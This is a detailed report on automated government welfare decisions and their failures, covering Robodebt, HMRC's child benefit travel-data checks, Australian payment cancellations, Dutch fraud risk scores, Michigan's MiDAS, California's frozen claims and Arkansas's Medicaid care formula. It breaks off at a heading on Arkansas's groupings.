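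The government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019, according to the 2021 court judgment reported in *Robodebt failures 'should have been obvious' to senior public servants, judge finds* (Jenkins, 2021). Not all of them had paid. The refunds announced in 2020 totalled $746 million for about 381,000 people, and the government wrote off $1.751 billion in debts. Some recipients had gone without food, and families and the media linked several suicides to the scheme.

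A class action first settled for $112 million. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes this as interest for certain group members and says the sum includes legal costs. The claimants' lawyers then used evidence from the royal commission to reopen the case, and on 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further settlement of $548.5 million. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 registered claimants will share $475 million of it, an average of $3,800 each. It puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. In September Parliament passed a bill to exempt the payments from certain deductions and income tests. AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* gave the end of 2026 as the payment deadline.

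Holding individuals accountable took longer. The royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which decided in June 2024 not to investigate because it thought it was unlikely to obtain significant new evidence (The New Daily, 2024). It later reversed that decision and began an investigation in April 2025. Its report, *Operation Myrtleford* (March 2026), found that two former officials, Mark Withnell and Serena Wilson, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Withnell had intentionally misled Department of Social Services officers in 2015, while they were preparing the proposal for Cabinet, and that Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017.

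The commission cleared the other four of corrupt conduct. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* notes that they included Scott Morrison, the social services minister in 2015 and later prime minister. The commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because key admissions they had made to it were inadmissible in criminal proceedings and the remaining evidence was insufficient.

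### Whether human review would have been enough

Robodebt had two faults that are easily confused: its method was unlawful, and the department had removed the people who used to check each case. The department's own systems show that either fault could occur without the other.

| | Officials handle the case | Software handles the case |
|---|---|---|
| Uses fortnightly earnings | Investigations before 2015 | Online reporting by current recipients |
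| Averages annual earnings by default | Pilot and manual version of 2015 | Online system from July 2016 |

The department had for years let current recipients report their fortnightly income online, and software calculated their payments with no official involved. Recipients could make mistakes, but they were reporting the fortnightly figure the law required. In the 2015 manual version, officials handled the files but applied the averaging rule, which did not establish what a person had earned in each fortnight.

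Suppose the department had kept the averaging rule but required an officer to approve every debt. The officer opens the file of the woman who lost her job and sees $26,000 from the employer, no declared earnings, 13 benefit payments and a debt of $6,330. The arithmetic is correct and the instructions require averaging, so the officer approves the debt. Even with an hour per case, she would have no reason to refuse unless she questioned the instructions. An attentive officer could also have caught other errors, such as when the early online system sometimes counted the same earnings twice because it failed to match two versions of an employer's name.

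Requiring officers to obtain payslips would have eliminated most of the false debts, because actual earnings would have replaced the average. Software with access to the same fortnightly records could have made the same correction. Where no records existed, the old guideline let officers average income as a last resort. On the Solicitor-General's reasoning, that too seems unlawful unless other evidence showed that the person's income was steady. Without such evidence, the officer should have raised no debt.

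So human review alone would not have fixed the unlawful method. In-house lawyers and tribunal members, whose job was to ask what the law required, did identify it, but they lacked the power to stop the scheme, and other officials ignored or concealed their conclusions. A change in the law would not have been enough either. If Parliament had authorised averaging retrospectively, the woman's debt might have become lawful, but the department would still have been demanding money based on a pattern of earnings she never had.

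The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made two recommendations on automated decisions, which mostly concern the rules and how outsiders can test them. The first was that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. Where agencies automate decisions, people should have a clear route to review, departmental websites should explain the process in plain language, and agencies should make business rules and algorithms available for independent experts to examine. The second was that the government consider a body with power to monitor and audit automated decisions for technical problems, fairness, bias and ease of use. Neither recommendation requires an official to approve every case, although the report calls for systems designed with "human agency" at their centre.

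Other recommendations respond to the failure of warnings to reach anyone who would act on them. The Royal Commission wanted budget proposals to include any legal advice on whether they needed new legislation, and the tribunal's successor to publish significant social security decisions. It wanted Services Australia to consult frontline staff on programme design and respond to their later reports. It also wanted debt collectors to wait while a person disputes a debt, unless a law expressly provides otherwise. The government accepted these recommendations, at least in principle. However, Terry Carney, a former tribunal member whose criticism of averaging had helped prompt the 2018 legal advice, argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the resulting reforms protect individual rights better than they address the structural causes of such schemes.

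## Checks lost when systems are scaled up or laws change

Robodebt's designers set out to replace officers' work with software, but an agency can also lose a check without deciding to automate. In Britain, the tax authority dropped a safeguard between a successful pilot and the national rollout. In Australia, Parliament required officials to make a new judgment before cancelling a benefit, but the agencies did not change their software or procedures.

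### A travel-data pilot in Britain

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Claimants must normally live in the UK, but HMRC does not ask them to confirm this again until the child turns 16, so it can keep paying a family for years after they emigrate. To find such families, HMRC had the Home Office, the interior ministry, match claimants against airline passenger records. The National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, describes the results in its investigation *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026).

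Passenger records are weak evidence of emigration. Airlines send them before departure, so they include people who never boarded. The match also left out ferries and Channel Tunnel trains, so someone who flew out and returned by ferry or train appeared to still be abroad. The Home Office warned HMRC that it could use the data to start an enquiry but not to decide where a person lived.

The pilot ran from March to December 2024. The Home Office identified 4,262 people in a random sample of 200,000 claimants who appeared to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. Experienced compliance staff then looked them up in Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system employers use to deduct tax from wages. If a UK employer was still paying a claimant, she probably still lived in the UK, and staff dropped her case without contacting her. This check took some judgment, because a company director or someone with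 a workplace pension can appear in PAYE while living abroad.

HMRC suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 people at once and wrote to ask for evidence that they lived in the UK. It found 61% of them ineligible, compared with 50% in its other Child Benefit enquiries.

### How HMRC dropped the payroll check

HMRC had planned to staff the rollout with people from the tax credits system, who knew compliance work. They were not available in time, so HMRC used temporary staff and considered the payroll check too complicated for them. At a workshop in May 2025, operations staff, analysts and policy staff moved the check from the start of the process to the end. In a written answer, *Child Benefit* (UK Parliament, 2025), a Treasury minister said HMRC had wanted to streamline the process and test employment during the enquiry instead.

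The change of order mattered because HMRC suspended payments as soon as it opened an enquiry. A check at the end could only restore payments that HMRC had already stopped.

Nobody senior approved the change, and no single senior official was in charge of the scheme. HMRC's internal auditors later found no formal assessment of the risks. According to an earlier equality assessment, the scheme would catch some eligible people, but they would face only a "small additional administrational burden".

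A cross-government board had to approve the data sharing, and in June HMRC asked it to allow a wider rollout, citing the pilot. HMRC did not mention the changes, which it regarded as internal procedure, and no rule required it to. The board therefore approved a rollout without the payroll check based on results from a pilot that had included it.

Between August and October 2025, HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries and suspended child benefit payments in all of them. Those affected included a family whose child had a seizure at the departure gate, according to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*. HMRC sent claimants who had travelled to the European Economic Area an untested form with 73 questions, up from 14 in the pilot.

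By mid-October, a rise in phone calls had alerted HMRC to the problem. But in the week beginning 20 October it opened 5,240 enquiries, more than in any other week. On 29 October it decided to restore a simpler version of the payroll check, which it trained the new staff to carry out. By mid-November it had used the check to reinstate 5,327 people.

HMRC told the National Audit Office that it had not used automated decision-making, because staff suspended each payment manually. Staff first filtered out some cases, such as claimants who had died or were already under investigation. But for everyone else, they had no evidence except the match, so the suspension was in effect an automated decision. Staff had more evidence to consider later if claimants sent it in. If a claimant did not reply, HMRC ended the benefit.

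Early figures overstated how many eligible people had their payments stopped. Dunton (2026), in *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*, reported that HMRC had resumed payments to 17,048 people, or 71%. HMRC then discovered that it had counted cases it never opened, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026). In a letter to MPs that September, HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), said that about 14,400 people (61% of closed cases) were eligible and about 9,300 (39%) were not.

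### How much the missing check explains

In the pilot, the payroll check had removed only about 12% of matches, which seems too few to account for the failure. The National Audit Office compared the outcomes of the two stages as they stood in April 2026:

| | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by the payroll check | 527 (before suspension) | 5,327 (after suspension) |
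| Confirmed eligible in other ways | 1,411 | 8,829 |
| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 | 9,010 |
| Still open | 0 | 628 |

The 12% understates the check's effect, because more than half of all matches were ineligible people. The check cleared 27% of eligible people in the pilot and 38% in the rollout. If HMRC had run it at the start of the rollout, roughly 5,300 people would have kept their payments. The number may be somewhat higher, since HMRC had confirmed some claimants as eligible in other ways before it restored the check.

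Even with the payroll check, 8,829 eligible people would have had their payments stopped. The pilot had also suspended payments to 1,411 eligible people, 39% of those it investigated after the check. At that rate, 23,794 enquiries would have led to suspended payments for about 9,200 eligible people. Much of the harm therefore came from the pilot's design, but the pilot was small enough that few people noticed.

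The harm came from suspending payments first and asking questions afterwards. In an internal document quoted in The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*, HMRC defended this partly as a way of "prompting customers to contact us to confirm their eligibility". HMRC also took the pilot's 61% as support for immediate suspension. But the pilot measured how well the data found ineligible people, which is little guide to what happens to the other 39%.

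The Home Office had also looked for absences in the previous 12 months in the pilot, but went back five years in the rollout. HMRC had not planned this and noticed only after the rollout had begun, because the share of claimants matched had stayed about the same. The longer period could catch someone who had spent a few months abroad in 2021 and had worked in Britain ever since. It also caught parents whose child was born after the absence. The longer period may be why the payroll check cleared a larger share of matches in the rollout, though the restored version of the check was also more lenient.

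Much of the publicity was about Northern Ireland, where people could fly out of a local airport and return through Dublin and across the land border, leaving no record of their return. The pilot had probably included only about 140 cases from Northern Ireland, an HMRC director told MPs in a hearing reported by Dunton, so the problem was easy to miss. HMRC eventually found that 744 of the 826 people it investigated there were eligible, an error rate of 90%, but they made up only about 5% of the eligible claimants caught across the UK.

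The missing check also explains a little under half of the fall in the scheme's success rate. HMRC found 61% of the people it investigated ineligible in the pilot and 38% in the rollout. Leaving out the people whom the payroll check cleared, as the pilot did, raises the rollout figure to 49%. HMRC attributes the rest of the fall to its decision that autumn to let people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents, which may also have let some ineligible people through.

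### What HMRC saved and what it repaired

HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million. It had assumed £128 million for the year, but fell short mainly because it completed fewer enquiries than planned. The savings came from ending payments to ineligible people, so dropping the check did nothing to increase them. Dropping it spared HMRC some skilled work at the start, but HMRC then had to answer more than 22,500 calls and carry out the check anyway. By April 2026, HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people.

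The pilot was the basis for the forecast that the whole scheme would save £366 million over five years, about £14 for every £1 spent. Marks now expects savings below the £350 million that the government published in 2024. To limit the loss, HMRC proposes to search a longer period for absences, this time excluding those that ended before the claimant's Child Benefit began.

HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026 with 50 new cases a week. It restored the payroll check at the start, added ferry and rail data, and excluded people from Northern Ireland who had travelled to Ireland. By late July it had closed about 650 of the new cases and found almost half of those claimants ineligible. Marks contrasts this with 39% in the first rollout, but that figure includes people whom the payroll check would now remove. Without them the first rollout's figure is 49%, a fairer comparison that suggests targeting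 has improved little so far. The share found ineligible among the new cases may still rise, because ineligible cases generally take longer to close.

The more important fix is that HMRC now gives claimants a month to reply before suspending payments. An eligible family that answers in time keeps its money even if the match was wrong.

### A new judgment that never reached the software

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework penalises people on unemployment benefits who miss appointments or fail to carry out other compulsory tasks. Contracted employment firms, called providers, record these failures as demerits. People enter the "Penalty Zone" if they collect enough demerits and officials find them capable of meeting the requirements. In this zone, they lose one week's benefit for the first failure and two weeks' benefit for the second. After the third, they lose the benefit for four weeks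 and have to apply again.

In the Penalty Zone, an official at Services Australia, the benefits agency, decides whether the person had a reasonable excuse. Until April 2022, the law said that the official "must" reduce or cancel the payment if there was none. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so the official had to consider whether cancellation was appropriate even after rejecting the excuse. The explanatory material gave the example of a jobseeker who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day. He may have no good excuse for being late, but four weeks without income could be far too harsh a penalty.

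The software did not provide for this second judgment. It cancelled the payment automatically once an official recorded a failure. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (August 2025) found that these cancellations were unlawful and that officials had not considered whether to cancel. Adding a "confirm" button would not have been enough, because officials could have pressed it without knowing that the law gave them a choice.

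The officials probably thought they were applying the law correctly, and until April 2022 they would have been. The amendment's wording gave officials much broader discretion, but Services Australia and the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), which sets the policy, both believed that it only supported existing practice. They had some reason to think so, because officials sometimes reinstated a payment soon after cancelling it, when the person gave a good excuse, and the government had wanted the law to allow for that.

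DEWR's policy team assumed that the lawyers knew how the automated process worked, while the lawyers assumed that the policy team understood what the new wording meant. The lawyers said they never designed the wording to support automated decisions. Services Australia came closest to spotting the problem in April 2021, when it asked about the removal of "must" and called a meeting "critically important". The agencies met four days later, and DEWR then wrote that processes would stay the same and that Services Australia had identified no impacts.

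Later checks also did not establish that the software followed the law. DEWR tested it against its business rules, but the Commonwealth Ombudsman could not establish that anyone had tested it against the law. Services Australia checked whether individual decisions had legal support, but assumed that the law allowed automatic cancellation. The 2022 Act also required DEWR's secretary, its most senior official, to set protections for people using digital employment services, but the secretary had not done so more than three years later.

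### The 964 and the 45

Outside lawyers raised the problem in September 2023 while advising DEWR on something else. DEWR took almost six weeks to ask formally for advice and received a draft in March 2024. It paused the cancellations on 4 July. The Commonwealth Ombudsman accepted that the position may have been unclear at first, but found that once DEWR had the draft, it should have acted well before July. By continuing, it had left jobseekers to bear the risk that the cancellations were unlawful.

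These 985 cancellations had affected 964 people. Another 45 people lost their payments automatically after the July pause, under a different section of the law. That section covers people who do not meet, within four weeks, a "reconnection requirement" set after an earlier failure. DEWR did not pause cancellations under it until 24 September.

DEWR decided to compensate only people who would have kept their payments if an official had exercised the discretion lawfully. By 1 December 2025 it had recommended compensation in 651 cases, about two thirds. On DEWR's own assessment, then, the missing judgment would usually have changed the outcome, although nobody can reliably reconstruct a judgment that an official should have made three years earlier.

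The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (December 2025) criticised this approach for requiring people to find old information to fix the agencies' mistake. DEWR did not tell them in its first letter when it had cancelled their payment. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected, but an average of 16% of people using the employment service.

The December report also shows why restoring the discretion may not be enough. Officials cannot consider a circumstance, such as homelessness, if they do not know about it. Providers' records often contained little about a jobseeker's circumstances, so the result depended heavily on how well the person could explain them to a stranger. Between July and September 2024, 61% of findings that someone was not capable of meeting the requirements were due to newly disclosed information.

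### Bringing the penalties back

In December 2025 the government funded human decision-makers to decide on payment reductions and cancellations. They will consider factors such as domestic violence and the risk of homelessness, according to DEWR's *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). The department also committed to removing automated decision-making where the law requires it.

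A Deloitte review completed in June 2025 found the software increasingly unstable and could give no assurance about the decisions it produced. Garbutt-Young reported in *System that cancelled welfare payments taken offline* that the government was shutting the software down for several months for a major upgrade.

In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* (2026), DEWR's secretary promised to resume each penalty only once satisfied that it would operate lawfully. On 26 October 2026, DEWR resumed suspensions for refusing work and cancellations for missing a reconnection requirement, the rule that had affected the 45. The Antipoverty Centre said in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (2026) that more than 80,000 payments were cancelled under the returning rules in a single year before the pause.

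DEWR points to changes in the software, better guidance and training. Advocates quoted in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reply that the government has not shown how it fixed the unlawful decision-making. The penalties for persistent failures, under which the 964 lost their payments, remain paused, but People Matters (2026) reports that DEWR expects to bring them back in the first quarter of 2027.

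## Fraud risk scores that stop payments before anyone has decided

HMRC stopped people's child benefit because of a match between two sets of records. Other agencies give every claim a risk score and act on the highest scores. The agency may stop a flagged person's payments, demand her bank statements or send someone to look round her flat before an official decides whether she is entitled to the benefit.

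### How Rotterdam built its score

Few agencies let outsiders see how their scores work. Rotterdam, which scored its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients between 2017 and 2021, gave journalists at Lighthouse Reports its model and the code behind it. It also accidentally disclosed the training data.

The city started with records of past investigations, 12,707 according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund. Each record included whether the person had breached the rules, deliberately or not, and 315 facts about them, such as age, gender, neighbourhood, command of Dutch and caseworkers' comments on physical appearance. A machine learning program searched for combinations of facts that distinguished people who had breached the rules from people who had not. It built 500 decision trees, each a sequence of up to nine questions such as "Is your gender female?", and fitted each tree to correct the errors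 of the trees before it. To score a current recipient, the software ran the person's data through all 500 trees and combined the results into a number between 0 and 1.

An agency has to set a threshold before it can use risk scores to select people. Rotterdam ranked all welfare recipients by score and referred people from the top tenth for investigation, about 1,000 a year on average. This kind of threshold produces suspects even if everyone is honest, because some people will always be in the top tenth.

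The model could learn only from people Rotterdam had already investigated. The city had chosen some at random, and others after anonymous tips or in campaigns aimed at a particular group. About half the people in the training data had broken a rule, compared with about 21% in a random sample of recipients. The data included only 52 people under 27, when a representative set would have had about 880. Yet age influenced the score more than any other variable, and young people scored highest. The city retrained the model every year, so if investigators looked mainly at one group, they would find most of their breaches there and the next model would rate that group as risky.

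### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose an agency has 100,000 claims, of which 2,000 are wrong. Its tool flags 5,000 claims, including 800 of the wrong ones.

| | Claim wrong | Claim in order | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 4,200 | 5,000 |
| Not flagged | 1,200 | 93,800 | 95,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

Only 16% of the 5,000 flags are right, so the agency investigates 4,200 people whose claims are correct, or leaves them unpaid. The tool still does much better than chance, since 5,000 claims picked at random would have included only about 100 wrong ones. It flags 40% of the wrong claims and only 4.3% of the correct ones. But there are 49 correct claims for every wrong one, so even that small error rate produces thousands of false positives. An agency could also advertise that its tool classifies 94.6% of claims correctly, though a tool that never flagged anyone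 would score 98%.

The harm done by false positives depends on what the agency does after flagging a claim. Suppose the benefit is €200 a week, each check takes four weeks, and people with wrong claims are entitled to nothing. If the agency keeps paying during the check, it pays out €640,000 on the 800 wrong claims. If it suspends payment, it saves that money but also withholds €3.36 million from the 4,200 people whose claims are correct. The two sums are not quite comparable, because those people should get their money back, whereas the agency may never recover the €640,000. But they still have to pay their rent during the four weeks they wait.

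Some people will not answer the agency's letter. If a tenth of the 4,200 people with valid claims stay silent and the agency treats silence as proof, it wrongly ends 420 claims. It then records 1,220 wrong claims instead of 800, and the tool's apparent success rate rises from 16% to 24%. If the agency trains its next model on those records, about a third of the claims labelled wrong will be valid.

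### How an investigation becomes a penalty

An investigation may come without the reasons and right of appeal that normally accompany a refusal, although the claimant can lose money, time and privacy. In Amsterdam, officials can demand bank records, summon claimants to city hall and sometimes visit their homes unannounced, and payments may be late in the meantime. More than half of the city's investigations of new applications find no wrongdoing, according to figures in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, says this can mean that the city has "wrongly harassed people".

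In Rotterdam, a flag sometimes led only to a check of documents. In other cases, investigators visited people's homes, where they reportedly sifted through laundry and counted toothbrushes. A woman in another Dutch municipality told Lighthouse Reports, for *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores*, that frequent checks and home visits had damaged her mental health. She had a high score on a fraud scorecard, though the reporters could not establish that the score had caused the visits. Danish authorities also use algorithms to look for benefit fraud, and one person in Denmark compared being investigated to "sitting at the end of the gun", according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists.

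Rotterdam rejects this account. In a letter to councillors, *Privacywaakhond tikt Rotterdam op de vingers* (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2023), the city wrote that the score had led only to a "re-examination", a periodic interview with an income consultant. It said fraud investigations were a separate procedure that began with a concrete report and used no algorithm. In *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*, an advisory opinion for the non-profit Algorithm Audit, El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues (2023) accept that a re-examination is not formally a fraud investigation, but add that people find it stressful and that an invitation can feel like an accusation. According to the city's audit office in *Gekleurde technologie* (Rekenkamer Rotterdam), recipients also could not see what part the algorithm had played in their invitation.

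### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency went further and let software decide who had committed fraud. Its Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) detected suspected fraud and automatically charged people with misrepresentation, according to Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges*. One woman who had claimed benefits after a cleaning company let her go received a letter demanding more than $13,000 in repayments and fines. In 2015 state officials defended the system as a way to save money, streamline the process and root out fraud, according to Michigan Public's *Michigan's unemployment system is an automated mess* (2015).

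Between October 2013 and August 2015, the agency recorded 53,633 cases of fraud. The state later re-examined 22,427 that the software had decided by itself and found that 20,965 of them, or 93%, were not fraud (Michigan Building Trades, *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims*, 2017). Some of these people may still have been overpaid because of an honest mistake.

The agency then turned to about 28,000 further cases in which, according to Government Technology, people had been involved to some extent. By May 2017 it had reversed 47.5% of those it had reviewed that year (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017). Cases with human involvement therefore had a much lower error rate than the others, though the two groups may also have differed in other ways. If the agency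 reversed the remaining cases at the same rate, staff had taken part in about 13,000 false findings of fraud, which would bring the total to some 34,000 people. The University of Michigan (2024) puts the total at approximately 40,000.

Appeals were a poor safeguard. The state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had not properly notified people of the accusations, so they could not appeal in time. When people did appeal, the fraud finding was upheld in only 8% of cases, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017).

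Michigan's unemployment agency settled one lawsuit in early 2017, promising clearer forms and no debt collection while an appeal was pending (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer determined fraud cases*, 2017). By that August it was refunding more than $20.8 million (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017). Claimants waited nearly nine years for a further settlement of $20 million, which the University of Michigan describes as repaying plaintiffs more than the agency had falsely claimed they owed.

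### California's frozen claims

After revelations of large-scale fraud in pandemic unemployment benefits, California's Employment Development Department and an outside contractor identified 1.1 million claims as potentially fraudulent. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2022), which advises the state legislature, found that the department had stopped payments on these claims without first notifying workers. Workers then had to verify their identity through the company ID.me or lose their accounts permanently, according to the office, as quoted in CalMatters' *How California mistreated its working families* (2022).

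More than 600,000 of the claims proved legitimate, but only after weeks of missed payments, so at least 55% of the flags were false positives. The remaining claims, just under 500,000, included those of any eligible workers who could not complete the identity check, so not all were necessarily fraudulent. A September 2020 report by a team the governor had assembled, cited by Lookout Santa Cruz, found that fewer than 1% of callers to the state's call centres reached a member of the department's staff.

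The department replied that the Legislative Analyst had misunderstood its recent efforts to improve the process. The department had used fraud-detection software from Pondera Systems but dropped it in 2016 because it cost about $2 million a year, according to the California Senate Republican Caucus's *EDD Systemic Failure Timeline*. After the pandemic, the state chose to spend more on fraud prevention, and the governor's proposed 2022–23 budget included six contracts with vendors.

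### A Dutch flag without a reason

In 2013, the Dutch tax authority adopted a model that scored applications for childcare benefit by their risk of being inaccurate, according to EDRi's *Amnesty International calls to ban discriminatory algorithms in its report Xenophobic Machines*. An official had to review high-scoring cases, but Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) found that the official got no information about what had raised the score.

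An official in that position cannot check whether the score is justified. She can only search the whole file for something wrong, and may then take a missing signature to be the explanation. If she finds nothing, she has the authority to clear the person but cannot do so with confidence, because the score may reflect something she missed.

The model learned from experience and flagged people without Dutch nationality more often. According to Against Child Trafficking's *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe*, parents on the tax authority's fraud blacklist also got higher scores, and people on the list could not find out why they were there. An unproven suspicion therefore counted as evidence of fraud risk.

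The authority wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. It is unclear how many of these accusations began with the model, because Lighthouse Reports notes that it was only one of the ways the authority selected parents. The authority abandoned the model, and in December 2021 the Dutch data protection agency fined the tax administration €2.75 million.

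### Whether scores direct investigators well

Agencies defend risk scores as a way to send scarce investigators where they are most needed. According to Rotterdam's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Re-examining benefit recipients*, an income consultant always examined the case and decided whether the benefit was lawful. The consultant followed the same procedure whether the score or another method had selected the recipient. MiDAS lacked this safeguard. A good score can also spare people checks such as the home visits that Amsterdam made to every applicant until 2007.

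But in Rotterdam the consultant decided only about the benefit. The decision to investigate was itself de facto automated, because people with the highest scores received an invitation unless, for example, the city had checked them recently. (The EU's highest court has since held that even a credit score can count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.)

Rotterdam's own evaluation found the model 50% more accurate than random selection. If random interviews uncover a breach in 21% of cases, that suggests a rate of about 32% for the model. In 1,000 interviews, the model would find about 315 breaches and random selection 210. The city would need 1,500 random interviews to find as many, so the model saved some work. But about 685 of the 1,000 people called in using the model would have had their benefits in order.

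In tests by Lighthouse Reports, people with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely to score above the threshold as people with good Dutch, and a migrant mother was more than five times as likely as a single Dutch man. The reporters did not have the data to check whether these groups broke the rules more often. Rotterdam's code included a test for over-representation, but the city confirmed that it had not used the test. The city later found similar bias itself and changed the variables four times before withdrawing the model.

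According to the register entry, the model processed no information such as age or health status. That is hard to reconcile with the importance of age in the model, or with the variables El Aazani and colleagues assessed, which include ADHD and visits to a psychologist.

Rotterdam last used the model in 2021 and gave up on a replacement because it could not rule out bias. The city still re-examines recipients through interviews, and in 2023 it found the benefit lawful in 89% of them, according to Gemeente Rotterdam's *Afdoeningsvoorstel motie 'Check de gemeentelijke check'* (2024). In the same document, the city promised a plain-language leaflet and a survey of how people experience the interview. In October 2025 it proposed revised rules for its algorithms, drawing on its auditors' advice and the EU's AI law (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2025).

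### Amsterdam's attempt at a fairer model

Amsterdam set out to avoid these faults. Its model, Smart Check, used 15 variables and excluded gender, nationality and age. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations and chose a type of model whose workings people can follow. An application that scored above 0.56 went to an enforcement officer, who checked whether it was worth investigating. If so, a second officer investigated, and a third official made the decision. The city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, therefore had more justification than most for stating that there was no automated decision-making.

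The first version of the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. But how unfair a model looks depends on the measure. In city figures obtained by Lighthouse Reports, the model wrongly flagged 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of all Dutch ones. Of the applicants it flagged, however, 33% of the non-Dutch were flagged wrongly, compared with 40% of the Dutch. The city chose to measure wrongful flags as a share of all applicants because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It then reweighted past cases in the training data until the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared.

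In mid-2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. It was meant to reduce investigations but mostly increased them, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. It also now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. Some of this may be chance. If the model wrongly flagged about 15% of applicants overall, random variation could produce a 22% gap between 800 women and 800 men.

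The surplus of investigations is easier to explain. More than half of the training cases deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people. A score learned from the training cases is therefore far too high for ordinary applicants. Assume that the score was accurate on training data split half and half, and that 7% was the true share among applicants. The odds that an application at the threshold deserved investigation were then:

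(0.56 ÷ 0.44) × (0.07 ÷ 0.93) ≈ 0.096

That is a probability of about 9%, not 56%. According to Lighthouse Reports, a higher threshold would easily have reduced the number of flags, but the new bias was harder to explain.

The project's manager wanted perhaps another 12 months of testing, but the city ended the pilot in November 2023. It had spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consultancy. In 2025 Bodaar said the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, found the decision difficult because the city went back to relying on caseworkers, who had their own bias. In the city's earlier tests, caseworkers had wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

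### Random checks as an alternative

A random check singles nobody out, and it gives the agency an error rate it can use to judge both its caseworkers and its score. It also finds kinds of errors that past investigators never looked for. But it requires many more checks. In the example of 100,000 claims, the agency would have to check 40,000 at random to find 800 wrong claims, as many as the tool found in 5,000.

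El Aazani and colleagues therefore recommend combining algorithmic profiling with random samples and criteria chosen by experts. They would allow profiling only under strict conditions, and only if Rotterdam can explain each selection. They would let the city use age and missed appointments but not postcode, gender or visits to a psychologist.

In an interim report of 7 May 2026, a Dutch state commission on discrimination and racism called on the government to end its current data-driven profiling and restrict further use, according to the University of Amsterdam's *Risk profiling by the government* (2026). The commission cites the student finance agency, whose checks on grants for students living away from home disproportionately targeted students with a migration background, as Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission* reports.

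An agency that changes how it selects people still needs a rule for when it may stop their payments. If the agency in the example chose 5,000 claims at random and suspended them all at once, about 4,900 people with valid claims would go unpaid, 700 more than with the score.

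## Home care algorithms that replaced nurses' judgment in US Medicaid

Several US states use allocation algorithms for disabled and elderly people who need help at home. These algorithms affect how much help a person gets by turning assessment answers into an amount, such as weekly hours of care or an annual budget. Arkansas and Idaho had to defend theirs in court, and the lawsuits exposed details that agencies seldom publish.

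### From a nurse's visit to hours of help

Medicaid is the public health insurance programme for Americans on low incomes. The federal government and the states pay for it together, and each state runs its own version. It covers nursing homes for people who need that much care. Under a "waiver", a state can instead offer them an aide at home, who helps them get out of bed, wash, eat and use the toilet. Home care is usually much cheaper. Arkansas estimated the average yearly cost at $18,170 for someone in its home care programme and $50,100 for someone in an institution, according to *ARChoices*, a client guide from Legal Aid of Arkansas, which sued the state.

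Until 2013 a state nurse visited each applicant, asked about 30 questions and decided how many hours of help the person should get each week. In practice the limit was 48 hours for people aged 65 and over, and 56 for younger disabled people, who had a separate programme. The nurse could allow for things that no form covered, such as a daughter who visited every evening or a bathroom too narrow for a wheelchair. Nurses in different counties could also differ in how generous they were.

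Arkansas then changed the nurse's job in two steps:

| Period | What the nurse asked | Who set the hours |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2013 | About 30 questions | The nurse |
| 2013 to 2015 | More than 280 questions, on a computer | The nurse |
| From January 2016 | More than 280 questions, on a computer | A formula |

A client might not have noticed the second step, since a nurse still came to the house and asked the same questions.

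### How Arkansas sorted people into 23 groups

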